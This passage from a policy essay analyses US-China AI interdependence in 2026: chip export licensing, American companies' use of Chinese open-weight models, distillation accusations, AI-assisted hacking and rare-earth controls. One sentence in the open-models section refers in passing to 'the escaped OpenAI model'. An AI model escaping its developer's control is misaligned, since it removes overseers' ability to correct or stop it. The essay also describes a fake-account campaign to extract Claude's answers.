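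The tariff does not address this danger. Even if it applied to the full sale price, it would have raised only about $600 million in the best quarter. As in the relative-gains example, a payment can balance what the two sides earn, but it does not make the chips less useful to the buyer.

Huang lobbied for months before the government approved H200 sales, and he largely got what he asked for, so the government did not simply override its own industry. The concession Nvidia won had limits. The company still could not sell its newer Blackwell chips in China, and by its own account the H200 review took more than half a year and allowed only limited volumes.

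The sales had two powerful American supporters in Nvidia and AMD, but many other American companies had no reason to want them and little to lose if they failed. ChinaTalk argues that only Nvidia and AMD gain from exporting AI chips to China. American AI developers compete with the Chinese companies that would use the chips, and American cloud companies compete to buy the same chips. In August 2026 Huang told investors that shortages were holding back Nvidia's growth. If so, selling a chip to Tencent may have meant that an American customer had to wait for one.

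### Why the Chinese government held back its own companies

The Chinese government's decision is more surprising, since Chinese developers said they needed the chips. Liang says DeepSeek has about a tenth of the computing power of the leading American companies. Alibaba and Tencent could have used far more than 10,000 H200s.

One reason for China to hold back was that it could lose the supply later. Within four months in 2025, the US government had stopped sales of the H20 and then allowed them again. American officials had also said openly that they wanted China to depend on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough chips to get them "addicted to the American technology stack". The remark was meant to reassure Americans that the sales were in their interest, but Chinese officials could hear it too, and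 Hirschman would have advised them to refuse the chips.

The other reason was to protect Huawei and the smaller Chinese chipmakers. A new chip improves as customers use it, because they find its faults, write software for it and pay for the next version. If Alibaba can buy an H200, it has little reason to put up with a weaker Chinese chip while that chip improves. Limiting imports gives Chinese chipmakers customers they would not otherwise have.

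Chinese companies might each want Nvidia chips and still gain from a limit on them. Suppose ten companies each gain 3 by buying Nvidia chips instead of Chinese ones. Each company that buys Chinese chips helps improve the next generation of them, which is worth 0.5 to each of the ten. A company deciding alone would give up 3 by buying Chinese chips and get back only 0.5, so it buys from Nvidia. If all ten have to buy Chinese chips, each gives up 3 but gains 10 × 0.5 = 5, and ends up 2 better off.

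Whether the limit helps the companies depends on how much the chips improve. If each purchase is worth only 0.2 to every company, they gain 2 and lose 3. Protection can also weaken a chipmaker's incentive to improve, because its customers cannot leave. Nobody knows yet whether Chinese companies gain or lose overall. A government that mainly wants independence from American suppliers might accept a loss anyway.

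China's decision to let in a limited number of chips suggests that the government wanted to help both its AI developers and its chipmakers. Ten thousand H200s are enough to help a company train better models but not to serve all its customers, so it still has to buy Chinese chips for much of its everyday work. Officials have not explained the limits this way.

### Huang and Patel on whether to sell

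Huang and Patel argued about chip sales in April 2026, when the Commerce Department was processing the H200 applications and the chips had not yet arrived. Patel said he did not know whether selling chips to China was a good idea, and that he liked to argue against his guests. ChinaTalk, which favours export controls, quotes both and says Patel won.

Huang's commercial argument is that Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips will write programs that run best on those chips, and rewriting them for other chips takes time and money. If these developers cannot get Nvidia chips, he argues, they will write for Huawei's instead, and Huawei will earn the money to improve. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) quotes him as saying that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

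Patel was more concerned with what China would do with the computing power. He compared a thousand copies of a hacking model with a million to argue that a rival that has already built such a model is still less dangerous if it can run only a few copies.

Huang answered that China already had enough computing power for this, saying "they've already reached that threshold and beyond". ChinaTalk objects that there is no such threshold, because armed forces, like companies, can always use more computing power. Huang also doubted that a shortage slows Chinese labs much, because they can compensate with cleverer methods. ChinaTalk replies that finding those methods also takes computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas.

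Huang's two arguments are also hard to reconcile. If China has all the computing power it needs, it is unclear why Chinese companies would spend $50 billion a year on more. He could answer that they want the extra chips to serve ordinary customers, and that a hacking model needs far fewer. But the same chips can do both jobs, so a data centre used to answer shoppers' questions in the afternoon can be used to search for software flaws at night.

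Patel's argument also has a weakness, because it sets no obvious limit on what to ban. If any extra computing power makes a rival more dangerous, the same reasoning would rule out selling the H20 and perhaps ordinary computer parts. It also assumes that danger grows in proportion to the number of copies. But a million copies searching the same software would find many of the same flaws, so the last hundred thousand would add much less than the first.

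Huang proposed preventing misuse through "dialogues with the researchers and dialogues with China", so that people would agree not to use AI for attacks. ChinaTalk calls this wilfully naive. By its account, the limits on hacking that President Barack Obama tried to agree with Xi held for perhaps three months, and Chinese hackers have since turned up inside American power grids, water utilities, ports and pipelines. That record is a reason to doubt promises from governments, but it is a weaker argument against researchers comparing notes on how AI systems fail, which requires little trust. Huang presented talks and chip sales as parts of one policy, but neither depends on the other. American and Chinese researchers kept meeting in 2025 and 2026 while Nvidia sold almost nothing in China.

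### How the two arguments have held up

Huang predicted that sales would keep China on American technology, but too few chips were sold to test this properly. The best evidence that he was right about the mechanism is that Chinese officials acted as if he were. They would have had little reason to keep out perhaps 600,000 chips if they had expected Chinese companies to buy Huawei's anyway.

Chinese developers still used Nvidia's technology by renting chips in Southeast Asia. The restricted chips involved were worth billions of dollars, at least as much as the licensed trade. The rentals gave Nvidia much of what Huang wanted, since it still sold the chips and the developers kept using its software. They also gave the Chinese government less to worry about, because the rented chips did not fill data centres in China. The American rule of 16 November targeted these rentals, and it may push more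 Chinese developers towards Huawei than the failure of the H200 sales did.

The loss of the Chinese market has done Nvidia little visible harm so far. Its revenue doubled in the year to October 2026. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects about $130 billion in the following quarter and assumes no revenue from Chinese data centres. Huang's more serious warning was that Huawei might eventually use its protected home market to become a rival in other countries, and two years of Nvidia's accounts are too few to show whether he was right.

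Patel's argument depends on how much difference the chips would have made. One way to judge this is to compare them with DeepSeek's total computing power, which Liang said was equivalent to about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, the family that includes the H200.

| H200s and similar chips | Number | Equivalent in DeepSeeks |
|---|---|---|
| Received by one large internet company | About 10,000 | 0.5 |
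| Sold in the quarter to 25 October 2026 (estimate) | 80,000–96,000 | 4–5 |
| Reportedly stored in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | 30 |
| Approved by the United States by 11 May 2026 | 879,868 | 44 |
| Requested by Nvidia and AMD | More than 3.4 million | 170 |

DeepSeek has built some of the world's best-known models with one such unit. Given these numbers, Huang was very likely wrong that the extra chips would not matter. If the approved chips had all arrived, China's developers could have tested more ideas, trained more models and run many more copies of them.

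The progress of Chinese models is less favourable to Patel. Graylin estimates that Chinese developers had cut the American lead to two or three months by spring 2026, before any licensed H200s arrived. In November Bessent said that attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese models for hacking. A shortage of chips therefore did not stop Chinese companies from building capable models. It may have stopped them from building better ones or running them as widely, but we cannot observe what they would have done with more chips. The first large deliveries came only between August and October 2026, so few models could have benefited from them yet.

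Chinese chip output matters to both arguments because it determines how much China loses when it cannot buy from Nvidia. Estimates are uncertain, since Huawei does not publish its output. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire (2025), in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, put Huawei's production higher but still expected it to supply only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025. He expected that figure to fall to 4% in 2026 because Nvidia's output would grow faster than Huawei's.

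If McGuire's figure for 2026 is about right, Nvidia could match Huawei's entire output by selling 4% of its own in China. That supports Patel's view for the next few years, because China has no substitute of similar size. But McGuire favors export controls, and both estimates are forecasts from 2025. They also leave out other Chinese chipmakers and any foreign-made chips that Huawei had stockpiled. James writes that Chinese chips have cornered their home market. That can be true even if output is low, because a small supplier can dominate a market that its main competitor cannot enter.

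Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips. If he is right, equipment is part of the reason. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese chipmakers could not produce even their present numbers without foreign tools, and that the Trump administration had done almost nothing to close the gaps in its controls on those tools. On this view, the chip sales Huang and Patel were arguing about matter less than sales of chipmaking machines, which add to China's computing power every year rather than once.

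Neither Huang nor Patel gave much weight to the possibility that the Chinese government would decide how many of the licensed chips to take. It more or less accepted the chips that its leading developers needed most and turned away the rest to protect Huawei. This may be the worst combination for the United States. The most capable Chinese companies got the extra computing power that worried Patel, while many others had to learn to use Chinese chips, as Huang had feared.

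If China keeps limiting imports, both arguments also become somewhat less urgent. American export controls cannot be driving customers to Huawei if the Chinese government has already done so, and American licences cannot add much to Chinese computing power if the chips stay in Hong Kong. But if the Chinese government decided it was falling behind in AI, it could release the chips within days, and the US government would already have approved them.

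### Huang's resignation and the end of shipments

PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reports that Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, effective immediately. He faced allegations of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power, including to Chinese companies. American intelligence agencies reportedly suspected the former executive of spying for China, which remains unproven. The US government is separately investigating whether Megaspeed diverted restricted chips to China. Megaspeed denies this and said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of such exports.

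Within days, the resignation had made it harder for anyone in the administration to defend Nvidia publicly. On 13 November Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for failing to act against Megaspeed. He said the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the trade representative's office had all supported restrictions on the company for months, according to *Bessent blames Lutnick’s Commerce Department for delay in curbing Nvidia chip flow* (The New Indian Express, 2026). The rule on overseas data centres followed three days later.

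So the scandal probably hastened a decision that much of the government already wanted. The administration still had no clear policy. In the same interview, Bessent said Trump had "made it very clear" that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100. But the Commerce Department had approved sales of hundreds of thousands of H200s, an improved version of the H100. A week later, Bessent called the H200 the most advanced chip China could buy and said no further restrictions were needed.

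On 17 November Kress told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping H200s and related chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, and neither government had announced a ban. The same day, Nvidia set up a board committee on national security, export controls and trade. The committee's chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

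Chinese limits had already made the trade easy for Nvidia to give up when the scandal broke, so the scandal was not the only reason it ended. Optimists expect companies to defend the ties they profit from, and Nvidia had defended this one for years while it hoped for a market of $50 billion. By November 2026, the trade made up about 2% of its revenue, and any sale to China invited questions about spies. Nvidia did not have to lower its forecast when it stopped selling to China, because it had never counted on the money.

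## Do shared models and software create a common commercial interest?

Nvidia needed permission from both the American and Chinese governments to sell its chips in China, and few chips arrived. Chinese AI models reach American companies much more easily because anyone can download an open-weight model without either government's permission. In 2026 American companies put these models into coding tools, legal software and travel services. The models seem to be better evidence than chips that commerce can soften the rivalry, but many of the companies that use them pay the developers nothing. This weakens the argument, which relies on people defending ties they profit from.

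### How a model crosses the border without a sale

A Chinese developer trains a model and posts its parameters on a public site such as Hugging Face. An American company, or a cloud provider working for it, copies them onto its own servers. The company can then train the model further on its own data and build a product on it. Customers' questions stay on those servers, so the Chinese developer cannot read them, and it cannot charge for the answers or switch the model off.

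In June 2026, Lindy, a San Francisco startup with 25 employees, replaced Anthropic's Claude with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 as its default. According to *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, Lindy rents computing power from a hosting company, Atlas Cloud, and pays no licence fee for the model.

Alibaba wants cloud customers and DeepSeek wants researchers, but Chinese developers also have other reasons to put up with this. MiniMax wanted outside programmers to build on its models, according to Graylin. Two other reasons seem likely. An American company that would never send its files to a server in Beijing may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own machines. And DeepSeek is too short of chips to serve the whole world itself, while American hosts that run its model supply their own.

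The leading American developers have more to lose. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together take in about $123 billion a year from businesses. If they published their best models, any cloud company could sell access to those models. The developers could also no longer suspend a dangerous user or withdraw a faulty model.

Some American companies do release weights, including Meta with Llama and, since 1 December 2026, Amazon with Ergo. Like Alibaba, Amazon rents out computing power, so it can make money from a model it gives away. Whether a company releases weights therefore depends partly on what it sells and partly on which country it comes from.

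### How much American companies use Chinese models

Estimates of Chinese models' popularity range from overwhelming to marginal, depending on the measure. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models, counts tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The blogger dshr (2026) quotes a count of downloads from Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that Ramp, which handles business spending, counts customers who pay for platforms that host open models. Menlo surveyed about 400 American decision-makers in September 2026 to estimate spending.

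| What is counted | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models' share of US companies' spending on open models | 89% | September 2026 |
| Chinese models' share of tokens on OpenRouter, worldwide | 55% | 2–8 November 2026 |
| Chinese models' share of generative-model downloads on Hugging Face | 41.4% | Reported September 2026 |
| Businesses paying for platforms that host open models, among Ramp customers that spend on AI | 6.1% | July 2026 |
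| Chinese models' share of US companies' spending on all models | About 3.6% | September 2026 |

The first and last rows come from the same survey. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) puts open models at 19% of usage but only 4% of spending, and 89% of that 4% is about 3.6% of all spending. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi alone receives 61% of spending on open models, and Llama 7%.

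Low prices explain why usage is so much higher than spending. Open models cost American companies an average of $0.13 per million tokens, and closed models $0.70. The open models' share of spending should then be:

(0.19 × 0.13) / (0.19 × 0.13 + 0.81 × 0.70) ≈ 4%

This matches Menlo's figure, so the estimates are consistent with one another, but the survey could still be inaccurate. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has some interest in finding that spending goes to the best closed models. A measure of spending may also miss companies that run a free model on their own servers.

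The token counts have the opposite bias, because cheap models attract customers who use a lot of tokens. On OpenRouter, the share of American companies' tokens that went to Chinese models rose from 4.5% in 2025 to a peak of 46%, and has been above 30% in most weeks since February 2026. But OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI use. In June, Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that 42.4% of businesses paid Anthropic and 39.5% paid OpenAI, far more than paid any platform that hosts open models.

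But well-known American products depend on Chinese models. Cursor, which makes a popular AI programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. Graylin recalls that Cursor had presented the model as its own work and had to explain itself when people learned its origin. 凤凰网's *美国AI风投报告，前三名全是中国模型* (2026) adds that Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models. *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the legal AI company Harvey built its first model, Tenet, on Kimi K3.

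### What they save

Lindy, which had been spending more on AI than on salaries, says its costs fell by about 95% after switching models, with slightly slower answers and no drop in the share of successful requests. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default models for its engineers and cut its AI spending by nearly half while its use of AI kept growing. Both figures come from the companies, and companies whose switch went badly are less likely to publicise it.

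The widest price differences are between models of very different ability. Anthropic charges $40 per million tokens for the output of Claude Fable 5.2, about 67 times DeepSeek's off-peak price for V4.1 Flash. A fairer comparison comes from a July test that dshr quotes, in which Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 did best. The work cost $48.99 with Fable and $11.99 with K3.

Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is close to the American leaders on some tasks. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical engineering work, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, though each company ran its own test under somewhat different conditions. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that it led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index on 3 December.

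Amazon is pitching Ergo as an American alternative. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

A weaker model can still save a company a lot of money. Suppose Opus charges $100 for 100 tasks and completes 85 of them. A company that tries Ergo first pays $10 and completes 65. Giving the other 35 to Opus adds $35, for a total of $45, and the company completes at least as many tasks as with Opus alone. This works only if the company can tell which tasks failed, which is easier for code, which it can run, than for legal advice.

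The same calculation shows what American companies would lose if they lost access to Chinese models. The bill would return to $100 if there were no cheap substitute, but with Ergo available it stays at $45, and the companies lose only the further savings a better Chinese model would have brought. Each good American open model therefore gives American companies less reason to defend their access to Chinese ones.

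### How distillation works

American developers object that some of these cheap models are good partly because Chinese companies copied theirs. The method, distillation, usually has four steps:

1. A developer collects a large number of prompts, such as programming problems.
2. It sends them to a stronger model, the "teacher", and saves the answers.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
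4. It trains its own model, the "student", to produce the remaining answers.

The developer can then test the student, find its weak points and go back for more answers.

In the version that researchers use on their own models, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as its words. At each point in a text, the teacher gives every possible next token w a probability p(w), and the student gives it q(w). Training adjusts the student to reduce:

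−Σ p(w) log q(w)

This quantity is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives "cut" a probability of 60%, "reduced" 30% and "halved" 10%. A student trained on all three probabilities learns that the words are nearly interchangeable. An outsider who buys answers usually sees only the word the teacher chose, so the outsider's student needs many more examples to learn the same thing.

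Developers commonly distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Graylin writes that most or all labs also distil one another's models, including within the United States. He adds that American labs can detect this more easily than Chinese labs can. A Chinese lab has to query a closed American model on its owner's servers, but an American lab can download a Chinese model and query it without anyone in China knowing. American labs also have less need to distil Chinese models, because Chinese labs usually explain their methods in papers.

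### The accusations against Alibaba and Moonshot

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic wrote to two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee about what it called the largest known distillation attack on the company. *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) reports the letter's claim that operators linked to Alibaba used roughly 25,000 fake accounts to hold about 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic had earlier accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of similar campaigns.

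This averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might make, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to spot. If the average answer were 2,000 tokens long, Alibaba would have collected about 58 billion tokens. Even at $40 per million, they would have cost only $2.3 million. Developers now train large models on tens of trillions of tokens, so the answers would have made up well under 1% of the training material. That is too little to replace general training, though carefully chosen examples near the end of training can greatly improve a particular skill.

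In July, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to build Kimi K3. Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, called the alleged distillation "a heist". Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 contained Fable's answers, according to Chow (2026) in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*.

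Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a new model in a record 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes experts who point out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The Chinese government calls the distillation claims "groundless" (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Cheaper, open and intelligent*).

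Xian's point is good evidence that Moonshot did not build K3 from Fable's answers, since 15 days is far too short to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch. But Moonshot could still have added Fable's answers in the last stage of training, which takes much less time, or used answers from older Claude models. The public evidence does not establish whether Moonshot used distillation.

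The case against Alibaba is more specific, but outsiders have to trust Anthropic about who was behind the accounts. If Anthropic is right, saying that everyone distils is a weak defence, because opening thousands of fake accounts to get around a ban is different from shrinking one's own model. But distillation is too common to explain by itself why Chinese labs are catching up. An engineer at a large Chinese technology company tells afraw, in *Topology of "China AI"*, that Americans who dismiss Chinese work as theft miss the chance to learn from it.

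Distillation gives the two companies opposing interests. The company training the student model gains from access to the teacher model, while the teacher model's owner earns a little in fees and helps a competitor that may offer a similar service for a quarter of the price. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to shut out Chinese developers, whatever it thinks about national security.

### Both sides close off access

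OpenAI began blocking developers in China from its models in July 2024. Anthropic went further in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), which extended its ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese companies. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company is therefore barred from buying access to Claude. Some people in China still use Claude through private networks or resellers.

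Around the end of June 2026, security researchers found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contained hidden code to identify Chinese users. Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba bans Claude Code over hidden Chinese user tracking* that the code looked for signs such as a Chinese time zone and left concealed markers. Anthropic called it an experiment.

On 2 July Alibaba told staff they could not use Claude Code in the office from 10 July. Shen (2026) quotes the internal notice in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns*, an article in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. On 8 July a vulnerability database affiliated with China's industry ministry warned of a "security backdoor" in the tool and advised users to remove or update it.

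Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that the official warning prompted Alibaba's ban, but the ban came before the warning. This order suggests that Alibaba acted on its own. It had just faced a public accusation from Anthropic, and it had an ordinary business reason to keep a rival's tracking code away from its programmers. The state then gave the same advice to everyone.

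The ban cost Anthropic no lawful sales because its rules already prohibited Alibaba from using the product. The companies had no business relationship to protect, so each could treat the other as a threat at almost no cost.

Xiao reports that American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models, and that Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies after the release of K3. China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism". A review makes more sense for an app that sends data to China than for a downloaded model that runs on American servers. But the developer of a downloaded model could still have trained it to write subtly insecure code in certain situations, which would be hard to find by testing.

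The American government also limits investment. Since January 2025 a Treasury rule has forbidden Americans to invest in Chinese companies that develop AI for military use, or any model that takes more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. For some less powerful models, investors must notify the government. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per token for each parameter the model uses at a time. A model that uses 50 billion parameters at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the limit, so outside military uses the ban covers only the largest models. In December 2025 Congress passed a law to codify and extend the restrictions.

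These rules prevent cross-border ownership, the tie that would best fit the optimistic argument. An American who owned shares in Moonshot would gain when the company did well and would have a reason to oppose sanctions on it. The Chinese government also objects to such ownership, as Meta found when it tried to buy the AI agent company Manus.

### Do cheap open models help attackers?

The strongest security objection to open models concerns hackers. A company with a closed model can notice suspicious requests and close the account. If hackers download a model, no company sees their requests, and they can train it not to refuse. They can also run as many copies as they have chips for.

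On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The centre added that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but otherwise not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

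This supports the objection to open models, but not a policy aimed only at Chinese ones. An attacker could use an open model from Amazon as easily as one from Moonshot, and the resold access shows that access to closed models leaks too. If the American government banned Chinese models, law-abiding companies such as Coinbase would stop using them, but criminals would keep the copies they had.

Developers can do more before they release a model. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. TNW's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That is a sacrifice for a company that competes on ability. But the model's predecessor had scored only 33%, so attackers still got a much better tool. Open models help defenders too, as Hugging Face found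 when it used GLM-5.2 against the escaped OpenAI model, but an attacker needs only one serious flaw that defenders haven't repaired.

### Who would lose from a break?

Chinese developers gain rather little from the American users who benefit greatly from their models. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) reports that use of open models grew 22.5-fold in a year, to about 2,900 trillion tokens a month. At $0.13 per million tokens, this usage costs about $380 million a month, or $4.5 billion a year. Even if Chinese developers received all of it, they would earn less than 4% of what businesses pay OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Much of the money goes to the companies that own the servers.

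How much a Chinese developer earns from an American customer, and how much it can withhold, depends on how the customer uses its model.

| How an American company uses the model | Who gets the money | What the Chinese developer can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a downloaded copy | Owners of chips and data centres | Future versions |
| Rents it from a large American host that needs a licence | Mainly the host, with any licence fee going to the developer | Future versions and the host's licence |
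| Buys access from the developer | The developer | Access to the model, at any time |

Optimists most often cite downloaded models, but these are the weakest of the three ties because they give the supplier little of the leverage that Hirschman described. If Chinese developers stopped publishing tomorrow, Coinbase could keep running the models it already has. It would feel the loss only as those models fell behind, and by then it might have switched to Ergo or a successor. In Keohane and Nye's terms, American companies would at first be barely sensitive to a break, and they would become vulnerable only if nobody else offered a good open model.

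So the tie gives the Chinese government little leverage and Chinese developers little reason to defend it. American customers would miss it most, but the gain is spread over many companies that could each find an alternative. Anthropic, by contrast, loses business directly to cheaper models and has already complained to the Senate.

The tie may become stronger as Chinese developers look for revenue. Zhipu lost more than 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than twice its sales. Moonshot's revenue had passed $1 billion a year by August. Since July, its K3 licence has required companies that sell access to AI models and have more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. 凤凰网 compares this to an app store taking its share.

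If large American hosts sign licensing agreements with Moonshot, the company will have American income to protect, which the argument that commerce can soften the rivalry relies on. The hosts will also depend on a supplier that the Chinese government could order to stop renewing their licences.

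## Does mutual dependence restrain the two governments or arm them?

The Chinese government gets far more leverage from rare earths than from AI models. Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers need for magnets, jet engines and electronics. In October 2025 China announced broad new controls on them. Within three weeks the US government had agreed to postpone a rule that would have put thousands more Chinese companies under export restrictions.

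This episode is the clearest example of dependence changing technology policy. But it happened because one government threatened another, whereas the optimistic argument relies on companies defending their profits.

### How a network becomes a weapon

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) call this kind of pressure weaponized interdependence. Hirschman had studied pairs of countries, such as Germany and Bulgaria, while Farrell and Newman study whole networks. These tend to concentrate on a few hubs because newcomers join the ones most others already use. Banks, for example, joined the payment-messaging service SWIFT because other banks used it. By 2016 SWIFT served about 11,000 institutions and carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year.

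Businesses build hubs to save money, but a government with legal authority over a hub can use it in two ways. It can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could observe every inmate. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

A government also needs suitable laws and agencies. American intelligence agencies could watch much of the world's internet traffic because it ran through American companies, but the government had no legal means to make those companies cut off other countries. With SWIFT, the United States and its European allies could do both when they agreed. Oil is harder to use this way because it has many sellers and no single hub.

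### What each country controls

The American position in chips depends on companies at several points in the supply chain, some of them in allied countries. Most designers of advanced chips use software from a few companies, mainly American ones. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of these chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print their finest patterns. The US government regulates these foreign companies partly through its foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. It still depends on allies for much of the enforcement.

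McGuire forecast that Huawei would supply about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure gives some idea of the strength of a position that spans too many stages for a single percentage to capture.

China's position is easier to measure. The International Energy Agency estimates that China does 60% of the world's rare-earth mining and 90% of its refining, as The Wire China reports. Evenett (2026), in *Divide and Rule*, puts mining at 70%, processing at 90% and magnet manufacturing at 93%. Refining matters more than mining because a country with its own ore still has to separate metals that are chemically very similar.

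The United States produced 8,900 tons of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2025, about a third of what it used. According to CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, 71% of its imports came from China. So China supplied nearly half of American consumption directly, not counting the magnets inside imported products.

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence in terms of a position in "an embedded network", and it is debatable whether a group of refineries is a network. A bank that leaves SWIFT needs other banks to leave too, but a magnet maker can switch to a new refinery on its own, so China's hold should be easier to break than SWIFT's once another refinery exists. Nvidia's hold on programmers is closer to the original theory, because each programmer benefits when others write software for the same chips.

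### From the April controls to the Busan truce

On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and magnets containing them. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength when hot. Some manufacturers had only about a week's supply of magnets. Evenett reports that Suzuki stopped making one car model in Japan and that Indian carmakers cut production.

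In late May the US government told the main suppliers of chip-design software to stop selling to China. The two governments had already agreed to pause the tariff war for 90 days, and a further deal in June was meant to restart rare earth shipments. The United States lifted the software ban in July. CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* warned at the time that the truce would probably be temporary.

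It broke down in the autumn. In late September the US Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on its blacklist. On 9 October China announced much broader controls of its own:

- They added five more rare earths to the list, along with processing equipment and technology.
- Foreign companies would need Chinese approval to export magnets if Chinese heavy rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. Ten cents' worth in a $100 magnet would be enough.
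- China would refuse most licences for military users and judge chip-related cases one by one.

China in effect copied the American foreign direct product rule. Evenett cites an assessment that an American company might have needed Chinese approval to send a processor from an American factory to an American laboratory. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff.

On 30 October Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea. China agreed to suspend the October controls for a year and to issue general licences, which let an approved customer import up to a set volume without applying for each shipment. The United States put off its rule on subsidiaries for a year and lowered some tariffs.

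The two governments described the deal differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) stated that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths. But China kept the April licensing system and still decides who gets dysprosium and terbium. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, the White House said only that China would address shortages. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* interprets this change in wording as tacit acceptance of the licences. Henry Sanderson of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, drew much the same conclusion in S&P Global (2026).

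### What happened when the year ran out

The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026, but on 23 September Bessent announced an extension to 10 January 2027 after meeting the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they had met "to see if we could do a bigger deal". He added that China was keeping its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but not buying enough of other farm products.

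China put its side into effect on 9 November. It extended the pause on the October mineral controls, a 24% tariff on American goods, special port fees and measures against 27 listings of American companies, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). A 10% tariff remains. The United States kept 178 tariff exemptions for Chinese goods until 9 January, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends China Tariff Exclusions as Bessent Seeks Busan Results* (2026). The AsiaOne article lists only Chinese measures, so it does not show whether the American rule on subsidiaries stayed on hold.

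On 24 November China also extended a pause on a separate group of mineral controls aimed at the United States. The pause now apparently runs until 27 January, although The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) also gives the date as "through 2027". China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026) reports that the Shenzhen summit had changed no tariffs. Trump and Xi are expected to discuss a longer extension at the G20 meeting in Miami in December.

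American courts could upset the arrangement too. They struck down tariffs that Trump imposed under emergency powers, and his administration plans to replace them under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices. China says it will adjust its own tariffs in response.

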